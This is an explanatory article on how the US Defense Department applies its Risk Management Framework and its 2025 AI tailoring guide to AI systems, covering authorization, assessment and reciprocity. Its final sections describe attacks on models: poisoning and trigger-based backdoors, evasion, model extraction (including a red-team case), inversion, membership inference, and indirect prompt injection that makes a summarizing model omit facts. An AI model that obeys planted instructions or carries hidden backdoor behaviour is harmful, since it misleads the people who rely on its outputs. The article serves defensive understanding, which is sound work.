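# Cybersecurity risk management frameworks for AI systems in defence

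## AI systems, cyber risk and the authorization of military computers

A cybersecurity risk management framework is a set procedure for deciding how much protection a computer system needs, checking that the protection works, and holding a named person accountable for the remaining risk. The US Department of Defense (DoD; since September 2025 also the Department of War) applies one to every system it runs, including weapons, and no system may begin operating without a current authorization. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) keeps this procedure for AI systems and adds advice on adjusting it. The procedure fits AI imperfectly because much of an AI model's behaviour comes from data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer.

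Five US bodies share the work. The DoD Chief Information Officer (CIO) sets the department's cybersecurity policy and issued the tailoring guide; *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) names Kirsten Davies as CIO. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes DoD's guidance on responsible AI. On its *Risk Management* page, it asks AI teams who their authorizing official is (the person who formally accepts a system's remaining risk) and refers them to the CIO's instruction. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, writes the catalogue of safeguards. It also publishes the process itself in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), developed with the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), DoD and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The National Security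 Agency (NSA) looks for vulnerabilities in national security systems (those that serve intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions) and supplies threat reports to the officials who authorize them. CNSS, whose secretariat is at NSA, sets minimum standards for those systems, and its rules take precedence where they differ from NIST's.

### Model, infrastructure layer and system

An AI system is one or more AI models plus the hosting environment that runs them, which DoD calls the infrastructure layer. A model is a trained algorithm together with the numerical parameters, or weights, that it learned from data. In a program that finds vehicles in drone footage, for example, the model learned its weights from labelled pictures. The infrastructure layer includes the processors and storage the model needs, the network that carries video in and detections out, and the software that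 controls who may log in.

DoD's glossary defines an AI system more broadly, as software that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning and learning. A hand-coded route planner might meet this definition. DoD's working definition is the two-part one, which it repeats in brackets through much of the guide.

In one place DoD also describes a model as "an algorithm and data set". This description is imprecise in a way that matters for security, because the training data and the weights can be attacked separately. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the training images, and altering the images doesn't change the weights until somebody retrains the model. DoD's own instructions for disposing of an AI system list the data and the weights as separate items.

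### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

US federal rules classify harm to a system's information under three security objectives. Confidentiality means that only authorized people see the information. An adversary who copies the weights of the vehicle detector can test camouflage against the copy until something works. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the information. An intruder who relabels missile launchers as trucks in the training pictures violates integrity, and the damage may surface only months later, when the retrained detector reports a launcher as a truck. Availability means timely and reliable access to the information. An air-defence crew that relies on a model to sort radar tracks loses availability if an attacker floods the server with queries and delays the model's answers, even if those answers are correct.

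DoD considers confidentiality and integrity "often the primary security objectives" for AI systems, and adds availability because troops need information in time. Placing availability after the other two looks wrong for an air-defence crew, though DoD lets the exact ratings depend on each system's mission and information.

### Security, safety and responsible use

Suppose the detector misses a truck because fog has blurred its outline. The next day the air is clear, but the detector misses a truck because the enemy has painted a pattern on the roof that interferes with detection. In both cases, the operator sees a truck with no box drawn around it.

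When fog makes the detector miss a vehicle, the problem is one of safety and performance. Nobody caused the error deliberately, and testers can estimate how often it will happen by collecting foggy footage and counting the misses. A pattern painted on a vehicle to defeat the detector is a security problem of the kind specialists call evasion. An average miss rate is of little use to a commander in this case, because the enemy will keep whichever pattern works and put it on the most important vehicles. Responsible use is a separate question that arises even when the detector works perfectly. It includes whether a commander may order a strike based on the detector's output, who must look at the image first, and who is accountable for a mistake.

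Intent alone does not distinguish security from safety. NIST lists equipment failure, environmental disruption and human or machine error alongside deliberate attack as threats to information systems, and it lists safety risk separately from security risk. A flood that disables a server is therefore a cybersecurity matter even though no adversary is involved. Like an intrusion, it compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Fog does not, because the image reaches the model unaltered and the model processes it as trained. On a strict reading, neither does the paint, since nobody broke into the system and the image accurately shows a painted truck. DoD resolves the question by listing evasion among the threats that cybersecurity teams should counter. This seems right, because those teams already plan against opponents who adapt.

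DoD divides responsibility among its offices along roughly the same lines. It leaves the expected performance of AI systems to CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit and autonomy in weapons to a separate directive, and it does not hold authorizing officials responsible for how well a model performs. Those officials should still consider performance figures in their risk decisions, and DoD's list of threats to models in operation includes bias and drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data) alongside deliberate corruption of data. The security official therefore still sees the detector's results in fog, and probably should, because an official who does not know how often it misses trucks in bad weather cannot tell whether a run of misses in good weather is suspicious.

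### The seven steps for an ordinary system

The binding rules are in DoD Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (DoD, 2022). The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by the DoD-sponsored information centre CSIAC, lists no replacement for it up to April 2026. The Risk Management Framework (RMF) has seven steps, with 47 tasks in total. An air base that wanted to run a maintenance database of which aircraft can fly and which spare parts are in stock would go through the steps as follows.

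The Prepare step contains 18 of the framework's 47 tasks. The head of the organization decides how much risk it will tolerate, and others fill the key roles. The system owner lists the kinds of information the database will hold. The authorizing official draws the authorization boundary, which encloses the components that one authorization covers. The boundary might include the database server and its backup disks but exclude the base's main network, which would have its own authorization.

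In the Categorize step, the owners of the system and of its information rate the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do as low, moderate or high. The civilian "high-water mark" rule applies the highest of these ratings to the whole system. For military systems, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), known as CNSSI 1253, keeps the three ratings separate. If a system holds stock records rated low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and moderate for availability (L-M-M), and readiness records rated M-H-L, it takes the higher rating for each objective and is categorized as M-H-M. Under the civilian rule it would be a high-impact system throughout, with stricter confidentiality and availability safeguards than its information requires. CNSS kept three ratings so that safeguards would match the system more closely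 and owners would have fewer changes to make afterwards. Managers may not adjust the ratings to get lighter or heavier safeguards. Since October 2023, DoD has required its organizations to use CNSSI 1253 for all their systems, including those that are not national security systems.

The Select step is the choice of safeguards, which the framework calls controls. NIST (2024) defines them as countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, or that manage privacy risks. The catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, sorts them into 20 families with two-letter codes. SI-7, for example, belongs to the system and information integrity family and covers checks for tampering with software or information. SI-7(12) is an enhancement, an addition that makes the basic control stronger or more specific. Many controls have little to do with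 software. Some families cover staff training, personnel and buildings, and PE-10 is an emergency shutoff. For each rating of each objective, CNSS marks the controls that apply, and those marked for a system's ratings form its baseline. In setting the baselines, CNSS assumes, among other things, that insider threats exist in every organization with national security systems and that skilled, persistent attackers may already be inside the systems.

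Few systems match the baseline's assumptions exactly, so owners adjust it. In tailoring, the owner adjusts the baseline for one system and records the reasons. For example, if the maintenance database has no wireless connection, the owner can remove the control on wireless access. An overlay is a ready-made adjustment for a whole class of systems; CNSS describes overlays as "a form of bulk tailoring" on which subject-matter experts have agreed. Overlays exist for space platforms, classified information and personal data, and the personal data overlay would apply if the base's records named individual mechanics. An owner can use both methods on one system. NIST's *Closed Isolated Network Overlay* is meant to reduce or eliminate the need for further tailoring, but owners may still tailor its provisions to a particular installation.

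An owner may remove a control when there is no risk for it to address, but CNSS does not accept a lack of money or ability as a reason. If the base cannot carry out a control it needs, it must find a substitute or record the gap and the resulting risk.

In the Implement step, the owner puts the controls in place and documents how. In the Assess step, an assessor checks that each control is in place, operates as intended and produces the desired result. The authorizing official considers independence when choosing the assessor. Suppose the assessor finds that staff have never practised restoring the database from its backups, and that the database software has a known flaw that the vendor will fix in the spring. The base can run a restoration drill that week, but the flaw goes into the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), the document that sets out how and when the owner will deal with each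 unresolved weakness.

In the Authorize step, the authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessment report and the plan of action. DoD reserves this role for government personnel, requires them to have relevant expertise in the technology, and judges them on their handling of cyber risk in annual performance reviews. The official can grant an authorization to operate (ATO), attach conditions to it, allow testing only, or refuse. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), on its page about this step, gives the purpose as accountability, since a senior official has to determine whether the risk is acceptable. An ATO therefore does not guarantee that a system is free of known flaws. The maintenance database can go live with the vendor's flaw still unfixed if the official judges the risk tolerable until spring and signs the authorization.

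During the Monitor step, the system owner tracks changes, assessors keep testing the controls, and the authorizing official revisits the authorization decision as the risk changes. This step continues until the base retires the database and disposes of its data.

### Where learned behaviour strains the process

NIST describes the framework as technology neutral, and its seven steps could cover the vehicle detector as readily as the maintenance database. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as a weakness or a repair.

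A vendor can fix a database flaw by changing some lines of code. The base then installs the patch, and a scan confirms that the old version is gone. A detector that misses trucks with a certain pattern on the roof may have no faulty line of code. Its behaviour comes from the combined effect of a great many weights, and usually nobody can identify which ones need changing. The team can retrain the model with painted trucks in the data, screen images before they reach it, or forbid crews to rely on it alone. Retraining may defeat this pattern but leave a slightly different one working, or it may spoil detections that used to be right. Recent work on the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue has largely concerned software patching. The August 2025 revision, made in response to an executive order, centred on making patches secure and reliable.

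DoD recommends SI-2, flaw remediation, for AI models as well as for the infrastructure layer. Under the CNSS rule on removing controls, an owner who selects SI-2 cannot later remove it on the grounds that nobody knows how to repair the model. The weakness has to go into the plan of action, and DoD expects teams to track and close such entries. The database entry would stay open until spring. An accurate entry for the painted roof might have no closing date, and the official who signs would be accepting a lasting risk of unknown size.

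False labels in a training set can change how the detector treats every similar picture, whereas a false entry in the maintenance database affects one record and leaves the software working as before. The attack surface, the set of points at which an adversary can do damage, therefore includes training data, the suppliers who sell it and the people who label it. DoD accordingly asks for protection of training, input and output data, records of where data came from and how reliable it is, and assessment of the data and algorithms themselves. The authorization boundary may not cover the collection and labelling of the pictures, which a contractor could have done years before anyone drew the boundary.

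Much of an AI system still consists of servers, accounts and networks, and ordinary controls stop an intruder from stealing the model's weights with a guessed password. Authorizing officials have also long approved systems with weaknesses they could not fix. Assessors have a harder job, because checking that a system works as intended requires a written specification of what it should do. For a model that learned its task from examples, the closest thing to a specification is often a set of test cases, which may not include what an adversary will try. Every access control, log and encryption setting around an image detector can therefore pass assessment, and the detector will still miss a truck painted to deceive it. DoD acknowledges that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much security evidence is enough for a model. It tells development teams to agree with their authorizing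 official on what each checkpoint must establish before the model proceeds.

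## The DoD tailoring guide and what it authorizes

The tailoring guide probably began as an overlay. In 2024 David McKeown, then DoD's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that his team had written an RMF overlay for AI. It covered what to look for in an AI environment and how to secure the training data, inputs, outputs and models. Overlays usually contain detailed instructions, but McKeown said this one was less "prescriptive" and called it "a start". MeriTalk, the trade publication that hosted the forum where he spoke, reported that he was wary of adding to the department's cyber compliance guidance, which people there already "despise".

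DoD dates version 1 of the guide to 2 July 2024. The revision history does not mention McKeown's overlay, though the guide and the overlay both came from the CIO's office and cover much of the same material. Version 2, dated 14 July 2025, made minor edits throughout and one large addition, which covers controls to consider when assessing the models themselves.

No later version seems to exist. In July 2026 the CIO's online library, by then under the Department of War's name, still listed the guide and DoDI 8510.01, the instruction that sets out the RMF, and showed no successor to either. Both could still become outdated. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* presented as a replacement for the RMF. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* also requires DoD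 to write an AI security policy covering threats such as model tampering and supply chain attacks.

### Advice resting on a binding instruction

DoD describes the guide's contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices". Its components (the military services, commands and defence agencies) may choose how to meet cybersecurity requirements, provided they follow DoDI 8510.01, a companion instruction on cybersecurity and an executive order. A sentence in the guide is compulsory if it restates a rule from another document. Its verb is a poor guide to this, because DoD uses "must", "should", "need to" and "will" throughout. For example, DoD prefers teams to build models by DevSecOps, a method in which security checks run at every stage of development, but they may use another modern method. A unit that runs an AI system without a current ATO, however, violates DoDI 8510.01.

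The guide runs to 47 pages. Its longest section covers an AI system from design through development, deployment and monitoring to disposal, and a shorter one covers authorization. Tables at the back list threats at each stage and match them with controls. The tables draw on interviews with DoD experts and on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE.

DoD leaves system owners and their colleagues to decide which of the listed controls are "appropriate and feasible". The word "feasible" seems to let owners drop a control for lack of money or ability, which CNSS does not allow. The two rules are compatible if feasibility applies only to controls that the guide would add to a system's baseline, though DoD does not say this explicitly. It does warn that tailoring does not allow anyone to accept unmanageable risks or skip RMF steps, and it expects owners to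 record deviations in the security plan, where the authorizing official will see them.

### An ATO for the host, an assessment for the model

The guide's central design choice is to require an ATO for the infrastructure layer but not for the model. The model must instead complete Assess Only, a process that examines a component's security without authorizing it separately. The results go into the authorization package of the system that hosts the model, and the official who signs that package accepts the risk of the host and the model together. A model that has passed its assessment may run only inside an authorized system.

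The legal basis is a paragraph in DoDI 8510.01 that exempts technologies "below the system level" from the ATO requirement but requires them to complete the Assess Only process. The instruction gives system components, hardware, software and external services as examples. It does not mention AI models, which DoD placed in this category in the guide. The classification makes sense for a file of weights, which does nothing until a computer loads it.

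Authorizing the system rather than each model also saves work. If every model needed its own ATO, a unit that replaced its vehicle detector three times a year would need three more ATOs. Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new ATO. The cybersecurity team checks that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the authorizing official decides whether the change is large enough to require a new ATO. DoD adds that a change in the system's risk posture should lead to a new authorization, but doesn't specify how large the change must be.

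For models, DoD prescribes a form of Assess Only called Assess and Incorporate. The team identifies the security requirements, tailors the controls, evaluates the model against them and incorporates it into an authorized system. DoD keeps the detailed procedure on its Knowledge Service, a website open only to people with a DoD certificate or sponsor, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the assessment is.

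### One model from request to decision

Suppose an intelligence unit wants to run a vehicle detector on its own servers. DoD sketches the process in a diagram labelled "notional". The unit states its need, and the owner of the servers begins the ordinary seven steps. Meanwhile, another team develops the model in a development environment with its own authorization. Before anyone buys training images, this team should start a plan for protecting the data. It should also assess the data for privacy problems and document its origins.

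After training, the team scans for known vulnerabilities, fixes what it finds and tests the detector's performance. If the team repairs the servers, it tests the detector again, because the repairs may affect the model. For example, an update to the library that resizes video frames could alter the pixels that the detector receives. If a high or critical vulnerability remains, the authorizing official can refuse to authorize the system or record in the plan of action why the system should go ahead.

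The evidence should include a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a piece of software's components. When a researcher publishes a flaw in an image library, the unit can check the list to see whether its detector uses that library. An ordinary SBOM lists software packages but not training images, so it would not reveal that someone had labelled a missile launcher as a truck. DoD therefore also asks for the model's acquisition source and training background, scan and test results, and a record of changes.

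Some of the detector's protection comes from the servers that host it. If those servers require a smart card to log in, the model's developers can rely on that control instead of building their own, which is called control inheritance. They can also see which vulnerabilities remain in the servers, and so which protections they can count on. But inherited controls do nothing against a painted roof, so a long list of them can make a model look better protected than it is.

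The model's evidence then goes into the servers' authorization package. A security control assessor reviews the whole package and sends it to the authorizing official. Under DoDI 8510.01, this official may revoke an authorization at any time but may not delegate the decision to grant one. If the system's risk is high or very high, the component's CIO must review the case before the official issues an ATO. DoD prefers to draw these officials from the senior leadership of the organizations that own the mission, not only from CIO offices, so that the person who signs must balance operational need against security.

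### Servers, clouds, weapons and edge devices

The model goes through Assess Only wherever it runs, but the authorization process for its host varies. A server on a military base goes through the full RMF, as does a weapon or an autonomous vehicle. Owners of weapons and autonomous vehicles should also consult DoD's security requirements for control systems and must follow its directive on autonomy in weapons.

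Cloud services can involve several layers of approval. A service authorized under FedRAMP, the civilian government's programme for approving cloud services, may hold public information for DoD without further controls, which DoD calls Impact Level 2. For non-public information, the provider must add DoD's own controls to bring the service to Impact Level 4. The Defense Information Systems Agency can then issue a provisional authorization. In a hybrid cloud, the mission's authorizing official can base an ATO on the provisional authorization but must still decide whether to grant it.

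An edge device is a computer that processes data close to where sensors collect it, such as a circuit board on a drone. If the board has its own authorization package, the evidence for the model goes in that package. If the board instead went through Assess Only as a component of a larger system, such as the drone with its radio link and ground station, it has no ATO of its own, and the evidence for both the board and the model is in the larger system's package. An investigator would have to identify that system to find out who accepted the risk.

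### A model that keeps learning

A base might use a model that flags unusual connections on its network and retrains every night on that day's traffic. An intruder who behaves slightly more strangely each day may teach the model to treat the intrusion as normal. The assessment in the package describes the model that the team tested, but by the end of the month the base will be running a model with different weights.

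DoD does not forbid a model from continuing to learn after deployment. It treats when to stop the learning as an operational risk decision, notes that the choice affects the attack surface, and calls for monitoring and configuration management (control over changes to the system) either way. Owners should define the conditions for retraining before deployment. DoD also calls for vulnerability and code scans whenever someone adds a new model, but it does not say whether an updated model counts as new. If every update counts, a system that updates nightly needs a scan every night and someone to judge the results. If none do, the evidence will soon be out of date.

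The authorizing official makes the final decision on whether a change calls for a new authorization. One workable approach might be to approve the updating procedure along with the model. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, and the system would return to the previous version after a failure. The guide contains the parts for such an arrangement. DoD notes that containers, which package a model with the software it needs, make it easier to roll a model back, and it expects CDAO and system owners to set performance thresholds. A fixed set of tests would still miss an intruder whose methods it doesn't cover.

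### A model that DoD cannot inspect

In August 2026 DoD added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its portal for generative AI tools. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that this followed months of security testing. According to DefenseScoop, DoD's announcements indicate that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini have all cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. An impact level applies to the environment that stores and processes the data, so it gives some reason to expect that a question about a convoy schedule will not leak, but much less assurance that no one tampered with the model during training.

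If a vendor runs such a model on its own machines and never hands over the weights, Assess Only applies, because DoDI 8510.01 counts external services as technologies below the system level. But DoD's assessors cannot check the integrity of the weights without access to them, and they may know little about the training data. They can send the model test prompts, study the vendor's documents and ask for security duties in the contract. DoD tells its organizations to hold suppliers to the security standards that the organizations themselves meet.

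A vendor may still refuse to describe the training data, claiming that it is a trade secret. Under DoD's general rule for systems without adequate evidence, the owner records the deficiency in the plan of action, and the system can receive only a limited authorization, an ATO with conditions. The official might, for example, forbid users to enter certain kinds of information. This rule is sensible when the evidence will arrive later, but it works badly when the vendor never intends to supply it, because the owner can never close the entry in the plan.

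Officials also have less time to press vendors for answers. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) directs CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

### One model in ten systems

If ten commands want the same detector, its developers can assemble the evidence once and copy it into ten packages, but ten officials must still decide, because none may delegate the decision. Reciprocity allows an official to accept security evidence that another organization has already produced, though DoD expects each official to review whether that evidence meets the needs of the new use. The bill of materials will be equally informative in all ten packages, but tests on desert footage will be of little use to a unit in northern Norway.

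Officials do not always trust one another's work. In the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (May 2024), the deputy secretary expected reciprocity "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great". Officials who cannot agree must go to their components' CIOs and, if that fails, to the DoD CIO, who reports to the deputy secretary every month on requests for help. This arrangement suggests that refusals are not rare. Congress has since asked for a policy that presumes reciprocity and a directory of all authorizing officials, according to *Modernizing the Department of Defense's Authorization to Operate Process For Agility*, a page from Carahsoft, a company that sells software to the government. Under such a policy, an official who refused reciprocity would have to explain why.

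DoD does not allow a receiving organization to refuse a system when the department's Information Security Risk Management Committee has accepted the system's risk on behalf of all of DoD. The Department of War strategy of January 2026 also adds pressure to accept systems. It calls for "rapid ATO reciprocity" and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. DoDI 8510.01 is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive the parts that go beyond what the law requires.

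Reuse also spreads failures. If an enemy finds a roof pattern that defeats the detector, that pattern defeats all ten systems that use it. DoD recommends keeping models in a secure catalogue where other units can find them, and keeping an inventory of each system's components. These measures help only if the unit that discovers the pattern can identify the other nine users.

### What the guide leaves out

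The guide contains no performance standards, which DoD leaves to CDAO and the components. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that work in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO found that CDAO faces problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that it define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum that is supposed to resolve Responsible AI issues. DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and an authorizing official should not assume that somebody else has already determined whether each of them performs well enough.

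The guide also excludes zero trust, an approach in which a system keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside the network. DoD reasons that zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved. That is true, but the exclusion leaves the owner of an AI system to combine two sets of advice without help.

DoD says little about classification, except that systems handling Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, must follow existing rules. It does raise the problem that facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive in combination. This is important for AI because training a model brings many facts together. For example, thousands of unclassified repair records might show which squadrons are short of aircraft. DoD asks data owners and classification authorities to discuss such risks, but gives no test for when a model has become more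 sensitive than its training data.

DoD does not apply the guide retroactively to systems already in operation, but it encourages owners to use it when they upgrade a system and says they should apply it in their annual review of controls. An old system should therefore meet the guide within about a year, though this is only advice.

### Discretion and its price

Each DoD organization sets its own risk tolerance for AI, within department policy, and may adjust the guide to suit its mission. This flexibility is useful because a model that schedules dental appointments does not need the same tests as one that sorts missile warnings. Testing methods also change much faster than DoD rewrites its instructions. The 2022 version of DoDI 8510.01 replaced one from 2014. Dave Erickson of the software company Elastic, who spoke at the same forum as McKeown, told MeriTalk's audience that complicated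 standards could keep useful AI out of more highly classified settings.

Delays in authorising software can be dangerous. *Outpaced* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". One person's belief does not establish that a lighter process would have saved anyone. However, an assessment of the new software alone would leave out the harm done by the old version while the new one awaits authorisation.

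The objection is that units may end up with different standards. One unit might hire specialists to attack its detector with altered images, while another runs only ordinary test images. Both could be following the guide and hold an ATO. The services also write their own rules. The Department of the Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) supplies definitions and scenarios to help Army staff decide whether a technology needs full authorization or Assess Only. Another service could draw that line elsewhere, so the same product could count as a component in one service and a system in another.

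DoDI 8510.01 imposes some uniformity by requiring components to use DoD's overlays, assessment procedures and standard values for controls that leave a number to be filled in, such as how many failed logins lock an account. This probably works well enough for passwords and backups, but it does less for tests of the model itself, for which DoD has set no common level of proof.

This is a particular problem for reciprocity. The more freely each unit chooses its tests, the less useful its evidence is to the next official, who may repeat the work that reciprocity was supposed to save. DoD could let each official decide how much risk to accept and still require every unit to record which version of a model the testers examined, what data they used and which attacks they tried. An official in Norway could then see that nobody had tested the detector on snow.

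## Threats at each stage of a model's life

DoD's lifecycle threat map divides a model's life into stages and lists the attacks an adversary could make at each one. Officials need this list before they can ask which attacks the testers tried. An enemy who wants the vehicle detector to overlook missile launchers could corrupt the training pictures before a contractor sells them, relabel them on the training server, or paint the launchers once the detector is in service. Only the buyer can question the contractor, and guarding the server is up to the developers alone, but both have usually finished their work by the time an enemy paints the launchers.

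DoD's map has four tables, with one entry for acquisition and design, four for development, 23 for deployment and three for monitoring. These counts are a poor measure of risk because the single acquisition entry covers hardware, data, software and models, while the deployment table has several entries for copying a model.

### ATLAS, the catalogue behind the tables

Most of the names in the tables come from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. MITRE began building it in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intrusions into ordinary networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an attack, such as getting stolen data out of the network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Case studies break down attacks on real systems into the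 techniques the attackers used.

ATLAS has 16 tactics and shares 14 of them with ATT&CK, because an intruder who has not yet reached the model behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from sending the model queries to holding its weights, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

The catalogue has grown quickly since DoD issued version 2 of the guide in July 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. AICSR's archived copy of the May 2026 data file, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), has 101 techniques. CyberDefenders counts about 170 including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies, while EC-Council, a certification body, counts 35 mitigations. The number of techniques therefore grew by about half in eight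 months, and the number of mitigations by about a third.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that much of the new material concerns language models and agents. MITRE now publishes a release every month and lets users filter techniques by maturity, meaning how much evidence there is that attackers can use them. The label "feasible", for example, marks a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting. An authorizing official could use these labels, which have no equivalent in DoD's tables, to separate laboratory results from attacks carried out against working systems.

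### Acquisition and design

DoD lists one threat here, a compromise of the supply chain through hardware, data, the software stack or the model itself. A circuit board might arrive with altered firmware, or purchased pictures might have false labels. A team might also download a ready-made model that somebody has tampered with.

DoD notes that an attacker sometimes needs further access before a compromised component is of any use. The difficulty depends on the component. If the firmware waits for a remote command, the attacker must get into a network that may be isolated. But if a supplier has trained a detector to ignore vehicles with a certain mark, the enemy only has to put that mark on its own vehicles.

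In the accompanying text, DoD adds compromised commercial products and vulnerable cloud or vendor designs. It says trust and integrity in the supply chain can mitigate most of these threats, but it also calls for testing in realistic conditions against an active opponent. Testing matters because an honest supplier can unknowingly pass on corrupted data. DoD also wants the intelligence community to assess whether the system gives troops a technical advantage. If it does, stricter rules against tampering apply.

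### Development

Poisoning is the corruption of training data or of the training process, so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. DoD divides it into three forms:

- **Data injection** adds new examples and leaves the original ones alone. An intruder might slip in extra pictures of launchers labelled as trucks.
- **Data manipulation** changes the inputs or labels that are already in the data set.
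- **Logic corruption** alters the learning process or the model. The intruder might edit the training program so that mistakes about launchers no longer count as errors.

The distinction matters because a check that every original picture and label is unchanged would detect data manipulation but miss added pictures and any tampering with the training program.

Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A detector with a backdoor might find launchers reliably unless they have a yellow square on the roof. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal this, because testers would have no reason to include yellow squares in the test images. DoD warns that such weaknesses "may not be easily detectable".

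US documents use the term "model poisoning" differently. DoD applies it to all three forms, while *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2), the standard reference on these attacks, treats data poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks. A contractor who promises to test for "model poisoning" might therefore mean only tampering with the model.

The table's other three entries are unauthorized access, improper configuration and the data access attack. Improper configuration requires no adversary. If everyone on a project can write to the folder that holds the labels, an engineer may accidentally overwrite them with an old version. In a data access attack, the adversary uses the training data to build a substitute model. A foreign navy that stole the recordings behind a sonar classifier could train its own classifier and estimate which of its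 submarines the original recognizes, without access to the original. The substitute would not match the original exactly, but models trained on the same data often make similar mistakes.

### The 23 entries for deployment

DoD lists the deployment threats by name, lettered from a to w, without defining them. The table below groups them by what the attacker gains. In the table, ML stands for machine learning, and an inference API is the interface other programs use to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs.

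| What the attacker gains | Entries in DoD's list |
| --- | --- |
| Access to the model or its surroundings | Model inference API access; broken authentication or access control; misconfiguration; ML-enabled product or service; physical environment access; full model access |
| Knowledge for planning an attack | Discover model ontology; discover model family; verify attack |
| A copy of the model | Extract model; replicate model; train proxy model; intellectual property theft |
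| Information about the training data | Exfiltration via inference API; invert model; infer training data membership |
| Wrong outputs | Evade model; erode model integrity; injection attacks; continue training after deployment |
| Lost service, time or money | Denial of service; chaff data; cost harvesting |

Some of these placements are debatable. An attacker can use an inference API to copy a model as well as learn about its data, and a successful injection can lead to almost anything in the right-hand column.

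A model's ontology is the set of categories it can report. An enemy that learns a ship detector has no category for fishing boats may start moving weapons in them. The model family is the general type of model, and knowing it helps an attacker choose a method. Physical environment access means control over what the sensors see, which an enemy has whenever it can paint or cover its own equipment. An attacker who buys a commercial product containing the same model gains another kind of access, and can study the model at leisure without connecting to a military network.

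### How the main attacks work

In **evasion**, the attacker leaves the deployed model unchanged and alters an input so that a person would still recognize a truck but the model would not. This is possible because the model learned which patterns of pixels went with trucks in its training pictures, and these are not always the features a person relies on. The painted roof is one example. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes would have the most effect. An attacker without them must learn from the model's outputs, or develop the attack on a copy, in which case it may not work on the original. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles to steer into oncoming lanes.

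**Model extraction** produces a second model whose outputs match the original's on the inputs the attacker cares about. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, reproduces a description of the technique in which the attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its answers as labels for training the copy. An enemy who captured a tablet with a working connection to a model that identifies radar signals could build a rough equivalent of that model, even though the weights never left the server.

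Attackers often copy a model as a step towards another attack. In 2020, according to CyberDefenders, Microsoft's red team (staff who act as attackers) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried it until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests that it should have refused. The loss of confidentiality therefore led to a loss of integrity. A unit that gives its model a low confidentiality rating because the model contains no secrets may be overlooking this kind of attack.

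**Model inversion** uses a model's outputs to reconstruct features of its training data. If a base uses face recognition at its gate, an attacker might recover a likeness of someone the system has learned to admit. The likeness may be blurred or partly wrong, but it could still help expose a member of a unit whose roster is secret.

**Membership inference** is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. It can work because models often respond more confidently to examples they saw in training. A foreign navy could play a recording of one of its own submarines to a captured sonar classifier. An unusually confident answer would suggest that the developers had a recording of that submarine, and so that someone had once been close enough to make it. The attack reconstructs no data, but in intelligence work the presence of a record in the training data may itself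 be secret.

**Denial of service** makes a model unavailable or too slow to be useful. An attacker can flood the server with queries, or send a few that each take an unusual amount of computing, which Vassilev and colleagues list as an energy-latency attack. A headquarters that depends on a model to translate intercepted radio traffic could lose the model during the hour when the traffic matters. Cost harvesting uses similar means to waste the defender's money or computing power. Chaff data, named after the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar, leaves the model running but fills its output with useless results. For instance, a field of cheap decoys could give analysts hundreds of false vehicles to check.

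**Injection** is an old attack on ordinary software, in which the attacker enters text that a program treats as a command. A badly written personnel database, for example, might carry out an instruction typed into the surname field. Programmers can largely prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them, which makes prompt injection possible. Suppose an intelligence cell uses a language model to summarize captured documents, and one document contains an instruction to leave out any mention of a certain bridge. The analyst may receive a fluent summary that omits the bridge. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from material the model reads and not from its user. The attacker needs no account on the system. If the model can also send messages or run commands,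 the planted instruction might trigger those actions too.

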